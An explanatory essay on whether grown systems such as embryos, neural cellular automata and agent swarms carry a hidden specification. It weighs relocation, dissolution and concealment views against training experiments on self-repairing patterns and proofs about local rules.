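# The hidden specification inside grown AI systems

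## What is a grown system, and what would count as its specification?

A grown system gets its final form from development, training or evolution rather than from a part-by-part design. Oak trees and large language models are both grown systems. A language model's developers choose the training text and the training objective, and an automatic procedure then sets billions of internal numbers. Engineers grow systems because some useful things are too intricate to design in advance. Before construction starts, a bridge's builder has drawings and the list of requirements they are meant to meet, so anyone who doubts whether the bridge is right can check it against them. A language model has no such drawings, and people disagree about whether it has anything equivalent to the requirements and where to look for it.

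The general term for such an equivalent is a specification, meaning whatever determines, from outside the growing parts, which outcomes count as right. The embryo is the best example of why "from outside" matters.

### Growth from identical parts

*Morphogenetic Engineering*, a University of York call for a conference session, describes conventional products as made of many different components that fit together in complicated but precise ways and work as their designers intended. A watchmaker, for example, can explain what each wheel in a watch is for. Many grown systems instead start from a seed, the state in which growth begins. Every part then follows the same local rule, an instruction that uses only the part's own state and the state of its near neighbours. The wave that runs round a football stadium works this way. A few people stand up, everyone else stands just after the person beside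 them does, and the wave travels round the ground even though nobody follows an instruction about a wave.

An animal begins as one fertilised egg. *Development of Multicellular Organisms*, a textbook chapter by Alberts, Johnson and Lewis (2002), explains that the egg divides into cells that normally all carry the same genome but come to differ because they use different sets of genes. The cells multiply, specialise, signal to their neighbours and move, all at once. They have "no commanding officer", and each cell responds according to its own copy of the genes, its surroundings and the signals its ancestors received.

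We know from experiment that the cells keep all their genes. *All from a Single Cell* (Fields and Johnston, 2010) describes how, in the 1960s, John Gurdon replaced the nuclei of frog eggs with nuclei from gut cells. Some of the eggs developed into complete, normal frogs, which showed that a gut cell does not form by losing the genes for everything else.

Identical cells become different in the right places largely through chemical signals. Fields and Johnston compare the process to a can of blue paint tipped over in the corner of a kitchen, which leaves a thick puddle near the can and a thin film at the far wall. In a fruit fly's egg, certain proteins thin out in the same way from the future head towards the future tail. If one gene switches on only where such a protein is plentiful, and another switches on at moderate levels too, the protein divides the egg into three zones, one with both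 genes on, one with only the more sensitive gene on, and one with neither. Biologists call this positional information. Cells can use it without having a plan of the whole fly. *A mathematical framework for understanding the spontaneous emergence of complexity* credits Lewis Wolpert with the idea that cells acquire a position in a coordinate system and then develop according to it.

According to preformation, an older theory, the parent's body already held a tiny, fully formed person who only had to grow. But that person would have to contain a still smaller one, and so on for every later generation, a flaw embryologists had recognized by the nineteenth century. Richard Dawkins offered a better comparison in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), likening the genome to a recipe rather than a blueprint. *Development is epigenetic* (2011), a post on the blog Why Evolution Is True, illustrates this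 with a raisin cake. No line of the recipe places a raisin two centimetres from the corner, yet the cake comes out with raisins spread through it at a certain density. Embryos develop somewhat more precisely than this comparison suggests, since fingers come in a fixed number and order while raisins can land anywhere.

An embryo's specification would have to include a standard for calling a deformed embryo a failure, and the genome alone does not supply one. Alberts and colleagues write that the genome ultimately "determines the pattern", but that is a claim about causes. The genome sits inside every cell as part of the local rule, and it determines how the embryo develops whether the result is healthy or, because the genome is damaged, deformed. Christiane Nüsslein-Volhard and Eric Wieschaus spent a year isolating flies with damaged genomes to learn how normal development works.

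### What can steer growth

A target is the particular outcome that something steers a process towards. The picture on the lid of a jigsaw puzzle is a target, because it shows the one correct arrangement. A criterion scores outcomes without storing the right one. A stopwatch, for example, can be used to rank sprinters, but it contains no record of how a good sprinter moves.

In machine learning, the standard is usually a loss, a number that measures how far a result is from what the trainer wants and that training makes smaller. Someone who copies a drawing onto squared paper and counts the squares that came out wrong has calculated a loss. This is a target-pattern loss because it is measured against the original drawing. Researchers have used this kind of loss to train neural cellular automata, which are grids of cells that all update themselves with the same small neural network. A loss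 can also express a criterion without using a stored pattern.

Artificial evolution uses a fitness function, a written formula that scores candidates and decides which ones reproduce. In *From Evolutionary Computation to the Evolution of Things*, Eiben and Smith describe choosing how a computer will represent possible solutions, defining a measure of their quality, picking parents according to that measure, and varying the offspring at random. A village baking contest would work the same way if the judges gave points for height and texture and everybody baked a slightly altered version of the winning recipe the next year.

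A selection regime is broader, comprising all the conditions that determine what survives and is copied, whether or not anyone wrote a score. A regularly mown lawn fills up with daisies and other low plants because the mower cuts the tall ones before they set seed, though the owner may never have thought about daisies. A farmer who keeps seed from the best plants falls between the contest and the lawn, having preferences but no formula. Eiben and Smith point out that people bred plants and animals this way for millennia without understanding how traits pass from parent to offspring.

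An attractor is a state to which a system returns from many different starting points, as a marble released anywhere inside a bowl ends up at the bottom. It differs from a target in that nobody has to want the system to end up there, though the two are easy to confuse because both are places where a process ends. A system can return just as reliably to a state that its makers consider a fault.

### Morphogenetic engineering

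Identical agents with identical rules readily produce stripes, spots, waves and clusters, but they do not readily produce a structure with particular parts in particular places. Embryos and the nests of social insects are exceptions. In 2009, the complex-systems researcher René Doursat and others launched the field of morphogenetic engineering to learn how people might build more such exceptions, with the goal of systems that organise themselves but have a planned architecture.

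The two halves of that wish are in tension, as people had noticed before the field had a name. In 2006, *On Engineering and Emergence* said it seemed "hardly possible" to combine self-organisation with an organisation imposed from outside. The paper argued that engineers could still do it by using the scientific method, but it considered the difficulty intrinsic and left open which problems they could solve exactly in this way.

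Doursat, Sánchez and colleagues (2012), in *Embryomorphic Engineering*, give a worked example. Their simulated cells lie in a plane, divide at random, and push and pull on one another as if springs joined them. All of them carry the same rules. To establish where it is, each cell keeps a counter. A source cell in the west sets its counter to 0 and sends the number 1 to its neighbours, these send 2 to theirs, and so on. Because every cell keeps only the smallest number it has received, its counter ends up showing how many steps away the source is. Sources in the east, north and south do the same. Subtracting the eastern count from the western one gives a coordinate,

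g_X = g_W − g_E,

which is negative in the west, near zero along the middle and positive in the east; the northern and southern counts give g_Y in the same manner.

A small network of simulated genes in each cell turns the two coordinates into a cell type. One gene, B1, is active only where g_X lies below −1/3, which picks out the western part of the swarm. Other genes divide the swarm along other lines. The gene for each type combines these divisions. For example, I4 = B1 × B3 × (1 − B4) is active only where B1 and B3 are on and B4 is off. Nine type genes mark out nine regions, and each region can repeat the whole procedure within itself to add finer parts.

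No cell holds a drawing of the finished body, but Doursat and colleagues chose the threshold of −1/3 and the formula for I4 to produce a certain layout. They call this kind of work "meta-design". The engineer has to start from the wanted form and find rules that will grow it, which is an awkward inverse problem. They proposed using an evolutionary search to find the rules. Progress in designing such systems by hand has been slow. *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms* (2025) still finds that general design principles are lacking and that building these systems is laborious and unsystematic.

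Optimisation has meanwhile taken over part of the inverse problem. Deshpande, Mottes and colleagues (2024), in *Engineering morphogenesis of cell clusters with differentiable programming*, simulated a growing tissue and wrote down only what they wanted from it. A computer then worked out how each connection in the cells' gene networks affected the result and adjusted the connections step by step. In one experiment they wanted equal numbers of two cell types, red and blue, and the loss at time t was

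L_t = |n_r(t) − n_b(t)|,

the difference between the number of red cells and the number of blue ones. Growth started from 4 red cells and 16 blue. With untrained networks the cluster was just as lopsided after 100 divisions, and with trained networks it came out balanced. The formula sets a target for the proportion of cell types and leaves everything else open, including where each cell goes and which chemical does what.

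In another experiment, they wanted a cluster to grow long. The score was based on the squares of the cells' horizontal positions, so a cluster stretched sideways scored higher than a round one. It used no stored picture. Training produced a mechanism in which non-dividing cells at one end release a chemical that suppresses division, so growth continues mainly at the far tip.

### Relocation, dissolution and concealment

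Someone who holds the relocation view would say that Deshpande and colleagues did specify the tissue, but in a different place. On this view, growth moves the specification into the loss, the fitness function or the selection regime, where the designer still has to say what is wanted. In their teaching slides *What is an EA*, Eiben and Smith (2011) come close to making this true by definition when they describe the fitness function as representing "the task to solve".

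We can test for relocation by changing the outside criterion and checking whether the outcome follows it. The red and blue cells already provide some evidence, since the same 20 starting cells formed a lopsided cluster without the loss and a balanced one with it. A stricter test would keep the cells, the seed and the training method, but use a formula that targets three red cells for every blue one. The outcome would have to follow the new criterion, not merely change, because a power cut would also change the outcome without being a specification.

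The dissolution view is that a grown system can have suitable goals without anyone having specified them. Engineers tend to give this view less credit than it deserves. People who cut across a park wear a path into the grass, and that path often serves them better than the paved one, though each of them only wanted to get to the other side and nobody compared possible paths. A suitable outcome would support the dissolution view if no outside criterion had shaped it, but the absence of a criterion is hard to show. For example, a researcher who runs twenty simulations and keeps the one she likes has applied a criterion, even if she never wrote it down.

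Defenders of relocation can also cheat, by stretching the term "selection regime". If the softness of the grass and the laziness of the walkers both count as specification, no possible case could be evidence against their view. They should name the condition in advance and show that changing it changes which outcomes appear. It also helps to ask about one feature of a system at a time. In the elongation experiment, the length of the cluster depends on the scoring criterion, but the suppressing chemical appeared in every training run even though it was not part of the score. Deshpande and colleagues suggest that the simulated mechanics, the lack of outside constraints on the cluster's shape or the choice of score may explain this, but they do not decide between them.

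According to the concealment view, growth leaves the specified goal in force but makes it harder to find and check. Evidence for this view would be a criterion that demonstrably shapes the outcome but that nobody can read from the finished system. The long cluster is a mild example. A rule that rewarded overall length, or likeness to a limb, might have produced much the same shape, so an observer could not tell from the shape alone which rule was used. A single criterion can also produce several mechanisms. Training for balance with a single loss produced three variants of the network for red cells and two for blue, giving six possible combinations.

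Relocation and concealment can both be true of the same object. Eiben and Smith describe an antenna that engineers evolved for NASA's ST5 spacecraft. The project produced many shapes that an expert would have been unlikely to draw. When the requirements changed, the evolutionary method quickly adjusted the designs, as the relocation view predicts. But someone without the project's records could measure the antenna's performance and still not know which of its properties the engineers had asked for.

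## How does a neural cellular automaton learn what to grow?

A neural cellular automaton suits this question because its makers can fully describe its rule, seed, training and intended outcome. Anyone can then change one of these and see what happens. In *Growing Neural Cellular Automata*, Mordvintsev, Randazzo and colleagues (2020) trained automata to grow small emoji pictures, such as a lizard, each from a single cell. Most later work builds on their method.

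Cellular automata are much older. In John Conway's Game of Life, from 1970, every square of a grid is either on or off and changes according to how many of its neighbours are on. People wrote such rules by hand and watched what they produced. Finding a rule that produces a chosen picture is the inverse problem again, and it is hard because there are so many possible rules. In *A New Kind of Network?*, a review with new experiments, Spitznagel and Keuper (2026) count 2^512 for a grid like Conway's. Some researchers had searched for rules by artificial evolution. Mordvintsev's group instead used a small neural network as the rule. A network's behaviour changes smoothly as its internal numbers change, so a computer can work out which way to adjust them.

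### What one cell does

Every cell holds 16 numbers. The first three give its colour as amounts of red, green and blue. The fourth, alpha, gives its opacity and shows whether it is alive. A cell with an alpha above 0.1 counts as mature, its immediate neighbours count as growing, and the program resets all other cells to zero at every step. The remaining 12 have no assigned meaning. Mordvintsev and colleagues compare them to chemical concentrations or electric potentials, and training can turn them into signals or a kind of memory.

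At each step, a cell receives information from the 3 × 3 block centred on it. Its input is its own 16 numbers, plus a left-to-right slope and a top-to-bottom slope for each, making 48 numbers in total. A fixed filter calculates the left-to-right slope by adding the three values on the right side of the block and subtracting the three on the left, counting the middle row double. The slope is zero where the block is uniform and positive where the values rise towards the right. The researchers chose these filters by hand because living cells often rely on chemical gradients.

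The 48 numbers go into a network with a middle layer of 128 units and 16 outputs. It has about 8,300 adjustable numbers, nearly all of them connection weights (48 × 128 + 128 × 16 = 8,192). Every cell uses the same ones, so they are the local rule. The outputs are changes to the cell's state:

x_i(t+1) = x_i(t) + m_i(t) · f_θ(p_i(t)).

Here x_i(t) is the state of cell i at step t, p_i(t) is the list of 48 numbers it perceives, and f_θ is the network with its adjustable numbers θ. The factor m_i(t) is randomly 1 or 0 with equal chance, so only about half of the cells change at each step. Updating all the cells together would require a shared clock, which the researchers did not want to assume. At the start of training the network's final weights are all zero, so an untrained automaton does nothing.

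Each cell receives information only from its eight neighbours, and it has no coordinates or copy of the picture. A signal moves at most one cell per step, so it needs at least 20 steps to get from the middle of a picture 40 cells wide to its edge. It usually needs more because each cell skips some steps at random.

### Where the picture comes in

The picture enters through the loss. Training starts from an empty grid with one seed cell in the centre, whose colours are 0 and whose other 13 numbers are 1. The computer runs the rule for T steps, choosing T at random between 64 and 96, and then compares the four visible numbers of every cell with the matching pixel of a stored image. In symbols,

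L(θ) = E_{T,m} [ Σ_i Σ_c ( x_{i,c}(T) − y_{i,c} )² ],

where i runs over the cells, c runs over red, green, blue and alpha, y_{i,c} is the value in the stored image, and E means the average over run lengths and coin tosses. Suppose a pixel should be pure green, (0, 1, 0, 1), and the automaton produces (0.2, 0.7, 0, 1). That pixel adds 0.2² + 0.3² = 0.13 to the loss. A perfect picture has a loss of zero.

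To reduce the loss, the computer works backwards from the final comparison through every step of the run and adjusts the network slightly, as in the tissue experiments of Deshpande and colleagues. It then starts another run. The cells never receive the image, which affects them only through these adjustments to their shared rule.

This is a target-pattern loss, and y is the target. The relocation view predicts that a different y, with the same cells, seed and training method, will give a different picture. In *On Growth and Form, and Function*, Hartl, Montero and colleagues (2026) froze one shared network of 12,416 numbers and trained about 25,000 separate sets of adjustments to it, each with a different emoji drawing as its target. With different sets of adjustments, the seed grew into a blue fish, a green lizard or a fire extinguisher. The outcome followed the stored image, which is the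 stricter kind of evidence that the relocation view needs.

The picture's orientation also depends on the automaton's two slope filters. When Mordvintsev and colleagues rotated these filters in a trained automaton, it grew a rotated picture without retraining. The stored image has a top and a bottom, but a cell can only distinguish up from down through its filters. The designers therefore settled part of the outcome when they chose the filters, before they picked an image.

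The formula does not score the 12 hidden numbers or how the picture forms. In *Structured Fluctuations and the Information Dynamics of Self-Maintenance*, a 2026 study that uses the same method, the pattern is complete after about 50 steps, well before the earliest possible comparison. The formula also does not score anything that happens after step 96.

### Same picture, three ways of training

In their first experiment, Mordvintsev and colleagues trained automata exactly as above and then let them keep running. Some patterns died out, others kept growing, and a few were almost stable. All of the automata had learned to produce the picture at the time of the comparison, but training had not scored what happened afterward.

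Training on longer runs and comparing the picture with the image several times along the way would be one remedy, but it takes a lot of memory because the computer has to store every intermediate step in order to work backwards. In their second experiment, the researchers avoided this by keeping a pool of 1,024 grids, which all started as bare seeds. In each round of training, the computer drew a batch from the pool, ran the rule on it, adjusted the network and put the resulting grids back. A grid drawn ten times has been through 640 to 960 steps, although the computer has never worked back through more than 96 at once.

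In each batch, the computer also replaced the grid with the highest loss with a fresh seed. Without fresh seeds, the automaton could have become good at preserving a finished lizard but lost the ability to grow one. Early in training, the pool filled with botched pictures. Training reused these as starting points, so it also adjusted the rule to correct them. The patterns now lasted because the picture had become an attractor.

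The third experiment added damage to the training. The computer sampled eight grids, replaced the worst with a seed and erased a randomly placed circle from each of the best three. Automata trained this way repaired themselves far more reliably. They also recovered from rectangular cuts, which the training had not included.

The image is the same in all three experiments, and so is the squared difference. Only the starting points changed. The loss can show this if it includes the starting state x(0):

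L_P(θ) = E_{x(0) from P, T, m} [ Σ_i Σ_c ( x_{i,c}(T) − y_{i,c} )² ],

where P is the collection of grids from which training starts. In the first experiment P contains only the seed. In the second it also contains the automaton's own earlier results, and in the third some of those results have holes in them. For each P the standard of success is different, because the automaton has to reach the picture from everything in P. Anyone who wants a lizard that heals has to put wounded lizards into P.

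The specification therefore includes the training schedule as well as the image. Someone who had the lizard image and the squared-difference formula but not the notes on the pool could not tell whether the lizard was meant to last or only to look right for a moment. The specification is also somewhat hidden, because nobody writes out the contents of the pool. They are whatever the half-trained automaton happened to produce, and the finished rule contains no list of them.

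Spitznagel and Keuper measured what the pool contributes. They grew emoji, erased a circular region after about 150 steps, and looked again 300 steps later. Their error measure m is a perceptual distance, which a separate image-recognition network computes from the grown picture and the target. The recovery score is

recovery = (m_final − m_damaged) / (m_before − m_damaged) × 100%.

A full repair scores 100% and no change scores 0%. Recovery was 59% with the pool and −196% without it. The negative score means the error kept rising after the damage, by nearly twice as much as the damage had added.

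The effect is large, but it combines several causes. An automaton trained only on short runs from a seed may well have decayed by step 449 even without damage. This method also draws its damaged training samples from the pool, so removing the pool seems to have removed training in both repair and persistence. The comparison shows that the schedule matters a great deal, but not how much of the 59% comes from each part of it.

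Recovery also depends on what the cells can perceive. With the pool in place, Spitznagel and Keuper raised recovery from 59% to 98% by letting cells sense a wider area. They conclude that repair improves as perception becomes richer, but their results only partly fit this. Simple fixed slope filters scored 85%, well above the 59% for learned 3 × 3 filters, although the fixed filters grew poorer pictures to start with. Perception is part of the local rule rather than the specification, so it affects how well an automaton can meet the standard but doesn't change the standard.

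Hartl and colleagues trained adjustments to the same frozen network to grow one emoji twice, once in the ordinary way and once with damage. Both automata grew the picture, and the one trained with damage was better at repairing it. The two sets of adjustments were almost unrelated, with a similarity close to 0, where 1 means the same direction. The low similarity is weaker evidence than it may seem, because separate training runs can reach the same behaviour with quite different adjustments. In the same paper, the adjustments for two ways of stretching a picture had a similarity of only about 0.1.

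They also tried to transfer the ability to heal. They took the difference between the two sets of adjustments, hoping that it amounted to "regeneration", and added it to an automaton for another emoji, but the result was largely dysfunctional. They also trained a small set of adjustments on top of an automaton that could not repair itself, which made little difference. At least with these methods, they could not add healing as a separate part and had to include it in the training for each picture.

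### Repair that nobody trained for

Before adding damage to the training, Mordvintsev and colleagues tested whether the automata from the second experiment could already heal. They took three models trained with the same settings, let each grow for 100 steps, and damaged the result in five ways, by removing different halves or cutting a square out of the middle. The lizard regrew strongly, although its training had never involved damage, and neither of the other two regrew as well.

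The researchers' partial explanation is that training had rewarded growing and stabilising but never self-destruction, so a damaged pattern was likely to do something other than fall apart. But they add that nothing prevented uncontrolled growth, a failure to react, or collapse. In terms of the formula, training had fixed only what happens from the starting points in P. A lizard with a missing half was not in P, though it may have resembled the malformed lizards that were.

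The lizard may have been so good at this because of its picture or because of the random numbers in its training run, since it presumably differed from the other two models in both. Training many lizards from different random numbers, without damage, would help show which mattered. *Transient State Reorganization and Cell Differentiation in the Developmental Dynamics* (2026) comes close to this design, with eight runs for every combination of emoji and update rate. But it follows the full 2020 recipe, including damage to three of the eight grids in each batch, so it cannot show how often models learn to repair themselves without being trained on damage.

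The lizard partly supports the dissolution view, since it had a useful ability that no one had specified: it could regrow after an injury. But the image it regrew was the one its makers had specified. No one could have counted on the ability either, because the same settings produced other automata that lacked it. An engineer could keep only the automata that healed, but healing would then be a specified criterion too.

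The lizard learned to grow and turned out to be able to heal. *Smart Cellular Bricks for Decentralized Shape Classification and Damage Recovery* (2025) describes a system that did the reverse. Its cells learned to tell in which direction a shape had been damaged, with more than 90% accuracy. When the researchers used these predictions to guide rebuilding from only a few cells, the system recovered almost all of the shapes, even though its training had never included such a start.

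### Machines made of blocks

*Growing 3D Artefacts and Functional Machines with Neural Cellular Automata* (Sudhakaran, Grbic and colleagues, 2021) extended the method from pictures, which only have to look right, to three-dimensional objects, some of which also have to work. The automata grew these objects in Minecraft, a video game in which players build from cubic blocks. Most blocks are inert, but pistons push their neighbours, redstone blocks power the pistons, and slime blocks drag whatever they touch, so players can build moving machines. The automata learned to grow houses, a tree, a 3,584-block cathedral, an 8-block flying machine and a 137-block crawling caterpillar.

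A block is either a piston or it isn't, so a squared difference in colour would make little sense. The researchers used cross-entropy, a standard loss that is high when a network gives a low probability to the correct type. At first the automata leaned towards "air", the type that stands for empty space. The researchers suspected that this was because air makes up most of the volume around many of the structures, which would let an automaton get most cells right by building very little. They separated the loss for air from the loss for solid blocks and added a further term,

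(U − I) / U,

where U counts the positions at which either the copy or the original has a solid block, and I counts those at which both do. If the copy fills exactly the right positions the term is 0, and if it builds nothing the term is 1. This is the relocation view at its most practical. The researchers did not have to design the growth of a caterpillar, but they did have to find a way of scoring caterpillars that empty space could not nearly satisfy.

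They then cut a grown caterpillar in half. An automaton trained with damage regrew 99% of the blocks, and one trained without it regrew 30%. The original caterpillar was the same in both cases, so the gap again comes from the training schedule. Here too, some ability to heal appeared without damage training. The tree could regrow to some extent, while the machines were worse at it.

Both percentages count blocks and do not measure crawling, though a single misplaced piston might stop a machine. The loss did not score movement either. The grown machines worked because the originals worked and the copies were accurate. A piston also has to face the right way, but the automata chose only the type of each block, so Sudhakaran and colleagues set every block to face north by default. They acknowledge that training on copying alone would not teach an automaton how a machine functions, and they suggest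 also scoring a flying machine by how far it travels. An automaton could then earn credit for a machine that flew well but did not look like the original.

### One rule and ten digits

In the examples so far, each rule, or each set of adjustments, has grown one thing. It is difficult to make a single rule store several targets, and Hartl, Levin and Pio-Lopez (2025), in *Neural cellular automata*, a review of the field, list limited storage among the method's weaknesses. One way around this is to give the cells a label for the wanted target. Sakour (2025), in *Conditional Morphogenesis*, trained one rule to grow all ten digits from the same seed. At every step, each cell receives ten numbers in addition to the 48 it perceives. The number for the wanted digit is 1, and the other nine are 0. The rule has 10,048 adjustable numbers, about 1,700 more than the 2020 rule for a single emoji. Most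 of the increase comes from the 10 × 128 connections that bring in the label.

The training images came from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training examples. The loss was the mean squared difference at step 64,

L(θ) = (1/N) Σ_n ‖ S_n(T) − Y_n ‖²,

where S_n(T) is the visible part of the n-th grown digit, Y_n is the n-th handwritten example and N is the number of examples. The cells receive the label "7" but no information about which of the thousands of sevens they will have to match. Under a squared loss the best single answer is then a compromise, the average of all the sevens. Sakour does find that the automaton grows a standard form of each digit and does not reproduce anyone's handwriting. There is thus no stored image of the seven that grows. The specification lies in the whole collection, together with the labels that say which images count as sevens.

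A separate digit-reading network recognised 96.3% of 1,000 grown digits. The errors were concentrated among the ones, about 30% of which it read as eights. Sakour attributes this to overgrowth, in which stray pixels at the sides of the stroke look like the loops of an 8. The loss may have contributed, because it measured squared difference and had no term for legibility. A few stray pixels add little to a squared difference, even if they change which digit a reader sees.

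The label explicitly selects the target. Changing it from 3 to 7, with everything else fixed, changes what grows, which makes relocation easy to test. Spitznagel and Keuper also changed the label during a run. Their automata could grow five emoji. After about 150 steps, when one picture was complete, they switched the label without changing the cells, and the old picture turned into the new one. Recovery, which here measures how well the automaton reached the new target, was between 94% and just under 100% for every kind of perception they tried. This ability also came from the training schedule, in which they switched labels at random on grids from the pool. For the same 3 × 3 filters, recovery was 96% with the pool and −125% without it.

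A label selects a target but does not define it. If someone had swapped the threes and eights in the training data, the automaton would grow an eight when given the label "3", and it would work just as well. An observer can tell from the ten inputs that there are ten options, but has to grow each one or look at the training data to learn what it is.

Sakour's digits could also repair mild damage, although their training used neither a pool nor damaged samples. After the program deleted a random half of a digit's active pixels, the digit was nearly complete again within 48 steps. The automaton without a pool that scored −196% for damage faced a different test. It had to fill a circular hole, whose middle has no surviving cells nearby, while scattered deletions leave survivors next to almost every gap. The digits also had to last for a much shorter time.

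Where the label is stored also matters. Catrina, Plajer and Băicoianu (2026), in *Texture Regenerating and Grafting Using Genome-Driven Neural Cellular Automata*, grew textures, such as woven or speckled surfaces, and stored the label inside the cells. Three of each cell's numbers form a code that picks one of eight textures. When an automaton was trained on only one texture, the pool alone was enough for it to heal. When it was trained on several, wounds tended to fill with patches of the wrong texture. Damage during training replaces a cell's whole state, including the code, with random numbers. Cells inside such a wound lose their label and can recover it only from their surroundings. A digit's label is supplied from outside at every step, so damage cannot erase it.

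Catrina and colleagues solved most of the problem by adding damage to the training. In each batch, they scrambled a circle with a radius of 15 to 25 pixels in the two best samples. The automata then repaired wounds of up to 25 pixels and often repaired wounds of 35, but beyond 45 the outcome depended on chance. Repair was also less exact than in the emoji experiments. The overall pattern came back, but fine details were often arranged differently. The loss allows this because it compares statistical features of the texture, not individual pixels at fixed positions.

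Designers can also put information about the outcome into the seed, though in most of these experiments the seed is a single cell that carries almost none. *Learning Developmental Scaffoldings to Guide Self-Organisation* (2026) describes a system that learns the rule and the starting patterns together, so the starting pattern can supply some of the information that the rule would otherwise have to contain. A mother fly does something similar when she places proteins at one end of the egg. The best learned starting patterns pushed growth in directions that made the target easier to reach, rather than simply sketching the finished picture. A person who examined only the starting pattern therefore could not count on recognising what would grow from it.

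## Does a robust local rule have to contain its target?

After training, the researchers could delete the stored image of the lizard and keep only the rule and a seed. An automaton trained with damage would still repair a damaged lizard and then keep it intact. Its rule must therefore act differently on finished and unfinished lizards. Yamins and Nagpal studied a simpler kind of system, a line of identical agents, in *Automated Global-to-Local Programming in 1-D Spatial Multi-Agent Systems* (2008). They proved that any rule that reliably forms a pattern in such a system also contains a test for that pattern.

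### A line of identical agents

Each agent is in one of a fixed number of states, such as 0 and 1. Its neighbourhood of radius r is the agent itself and up to r agents on either side, so at radius 2 an agent in the middle of the line has a neighbourhood of five. Agents can distinguish left from right, and those near an end can detect that neighbours are missing. Here, a local rule is a lookup table that lists every possible neighbourhood and gives the next state of the agent at its centre. All agents use the same table.

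A pattern is a set of allowed arrangements. For example, the pattern 1000 consists of 1000, 10001000, 100010001000 and so on, one for each length divisible by four.

The agents may update all at once, one at a time or in any mixture. An order of updating is fair if every agent keeps getting turns. A rule is a robust solution to a pattern if, from every starting arrangement and under every fair order, the line eventually reaches an arrangement in the pattern and then stops changing. This requirement applies only to lengths for which the pattern has an arrangement, because a rule cannot add or remove agents.

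Yamins (2007), in *Tutorial Notes*, gives a small example for the pattern 10, whose arrangements are 10, 1010, 101010 and so on. The leftmost agent always takes state 1, and every other agent takes the opposite of its left neighbour's state. If four agents start at 0 and update together, the line goes through

0000 → 1111 → 1000 → 1011 → 1010

and then stops. Under another order it takes another route to the same result. Once the first few agents are correct they never change again, and the next agent along becomes correct at its next turn. The line needs no seed, since any starting arrangement will do.

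### The test inside the rule

Suppose that a rule F is a robust solution to some pattern. Go through its lookup table and mark each neighbourhood b in which the rule changes nothing:

Θ(b) = 1 if F(b) is the state that the centre of b already has, and Θ(b) = 0 otherwise.

For a whole arrangement X of n agents, multiply the marks of all their neighbourhoods:

Θ(X) = Θ(b₁) × Θ(b₂) × … × Θ(bₙ).

The product is 1 only if every agent's neighbourhood has a mark. In that case no agent ever changes, whatever the order of updating, so a line that starts in X stays in X. But because the rule is robust, that line must end up in the pattern, so X must already belong to the pattern.

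We also need to show that Θ accepts something. At any length for which the pattern has an arrangement, the line must settle. After that, every agent still gets turns but none changes, so every neighbourhood in the settled line has a mark. Θ therefore accepts at least one arrangement of each such length and nothing outside the pattern, which makes it a recogniser for the pattern. Yamins and Nagpal call a pattern with such a recogniser locally checkable.

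The argument applies only to lengths at which the pattern has an arrangement. The rule for 10 brings a line of three agents to rest at 101, which is not in the pattern, but the definition of a robust solution sets no requirements for odd lengths.

The proof holds whether an engineer wrote the rule by hand or a computer evolved or trained it. Yamins compares the recogniser to a list of valid parts. The recogniser accepts any arrangement that can be built by fitting those parts together, so a short table can hold a pattern with arrangements of unlimited length without containing a picture of the finished line.

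### One pattern that works and one that does not

The recogniser looks exactly as far as the rule does, so a pattern that needs a recogniser of radius 2 also needs a rule of at least radius 2. The pattern 1000 is an example. With the central agent in brackets, its recogniser accepts four neighbourhoods in the middle of the line,

00(1)00, 01(0)00, 10(0)01 and 00(0)10,

and four near the ends, (1)00, 1(0)00, 10(0)0 and 00(0). Anything built from these parts is a repetition of 1000.

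Radius 1 is too small for a robust rule. Such a rule would have to leave 10001000 unchanged, since this is the only allowed arrangement of eight agents. It would therefore have to change nothing in the neighbourhoods (1)0, 1(0)0, 0(0)0 and 0(0), which all occur in that arrangement. But 10000000 consists entirely of these four neighbourhoods, so a line that started as 10000000 would never reach the pattern.

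This holds for agents with two states. Agents with four states can instead form 12341234, which carries the same information. A radius of 1 is then enough, because each state has only one correct successor. Yamins and Nagpal give general methods for reducing the radius by adding states.

For some patterns, no radius is enough. Suppose the target is a line whose first half is ones and second half is zeros, and the rule has radius 10. On a line of 100 agents, the rule must leave 50 ones followed by 50 zeros unchanged. But it must then also leave 51 ones followed by 49 zeros unchanged, because every neighbourhood in that line also occurs in the correct one. No neighbourhood is wide enough to include both the border and an end of the line. The same argument works for any larger radius on a long enough line, so no rule of this kind can robustly grow the pattern, even though one sentence is enough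 to describe it.

The looser pattern "some ones, then some zeros" is easy to check at radius 1. Comparing the two lengths is hard because it requires counting, and an agent with a fixed number of states can count only up to a fixed limit. The simulated cells of Doursat and colleagues do not have this limit, because each keeps counters that show how many steps away the sources are. If the agents on the line had such counters, each could take state 1 whenever the left end was nearer than the right. That would solve the problem from any start, but longer lines would need counters that hold larger numbers.

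### From a test back to a rule

The converse is also true. Yamins and Nagpal construct a robust rule of radius 2r + 2 from any recogniser of radius r. If the pattern uses m states, their rule needs m + 2 more as temporary markers.

The construction is simplest when every correct beginning has only one correct continuation, as in 1000. The first agent to the right of a correct beginning takes the only state that continues it, and each following agent does the same in turn until the pattern is correct all the way to the right end.

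Other patterns allow a choice. One is any number of 100s followed by any number of 1000s. After an initial 100, the next agent may be 0, to complete a 1000, or 1, to begin another unit. Only 1001000 fits on a line of seven agents. The rule tries the lower number first, so it writes 1000, begins a second 1000 and runs out of agents at 1000100. A marker then travels left to the nearest agent with an untried alternative, the fourth, which changes from 0 to 1. A new sweep to the right completes 1001000.

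The line thus goes through the possible arrangements one at a time in a fixed order. This can take exponentially many steps, though Yamins and Nagpal mention a faster version whose running time is proportional to the length of the line. If no arrangement of the right length exists, the search never ends.

The search procedure is the same for every pattern, so two rules built this way for different patterns differ only in their recognisers. The target is therefore located in the rule's recogniser. This is good evidence for the relocation view, at least for systems built by this method.

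Yamins and Nagpal turned the construction into a "global-to-local compiler", a program that takes a description of a pattern and produces a rule for it. The user supplies a few sample arrangements and a radius. The compiler collects every neighbourhood of that radius in the samples, accepts only these, and builds the rule. Suppose the only sample is 100000010000001000000. At radius 4 the compiler produces a rule for repetitions of 1000000, which is probably what the user meant. At radius 2 it accepts any line that begins with a one and has at least four zeros after every one. The radius is part of the specification too, since changing it changes the result for the same sample.

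Coppola, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *Provable Emergent Pattern Formation by a Swarm*, use a similar list of parts for simulated robots that sense only their neighbours, cannot communicate and have no description of the overall formation. They list the local views that robots have in the finished formation and check that these views can occur together only in that formation. A robot with a listed view stays where it is, and the others keep moving. The check must also include views from which a robot has no safe move, because a stuck robot stays still too. If the listed views could fit together into another formation, the robots need longer-range sensors.

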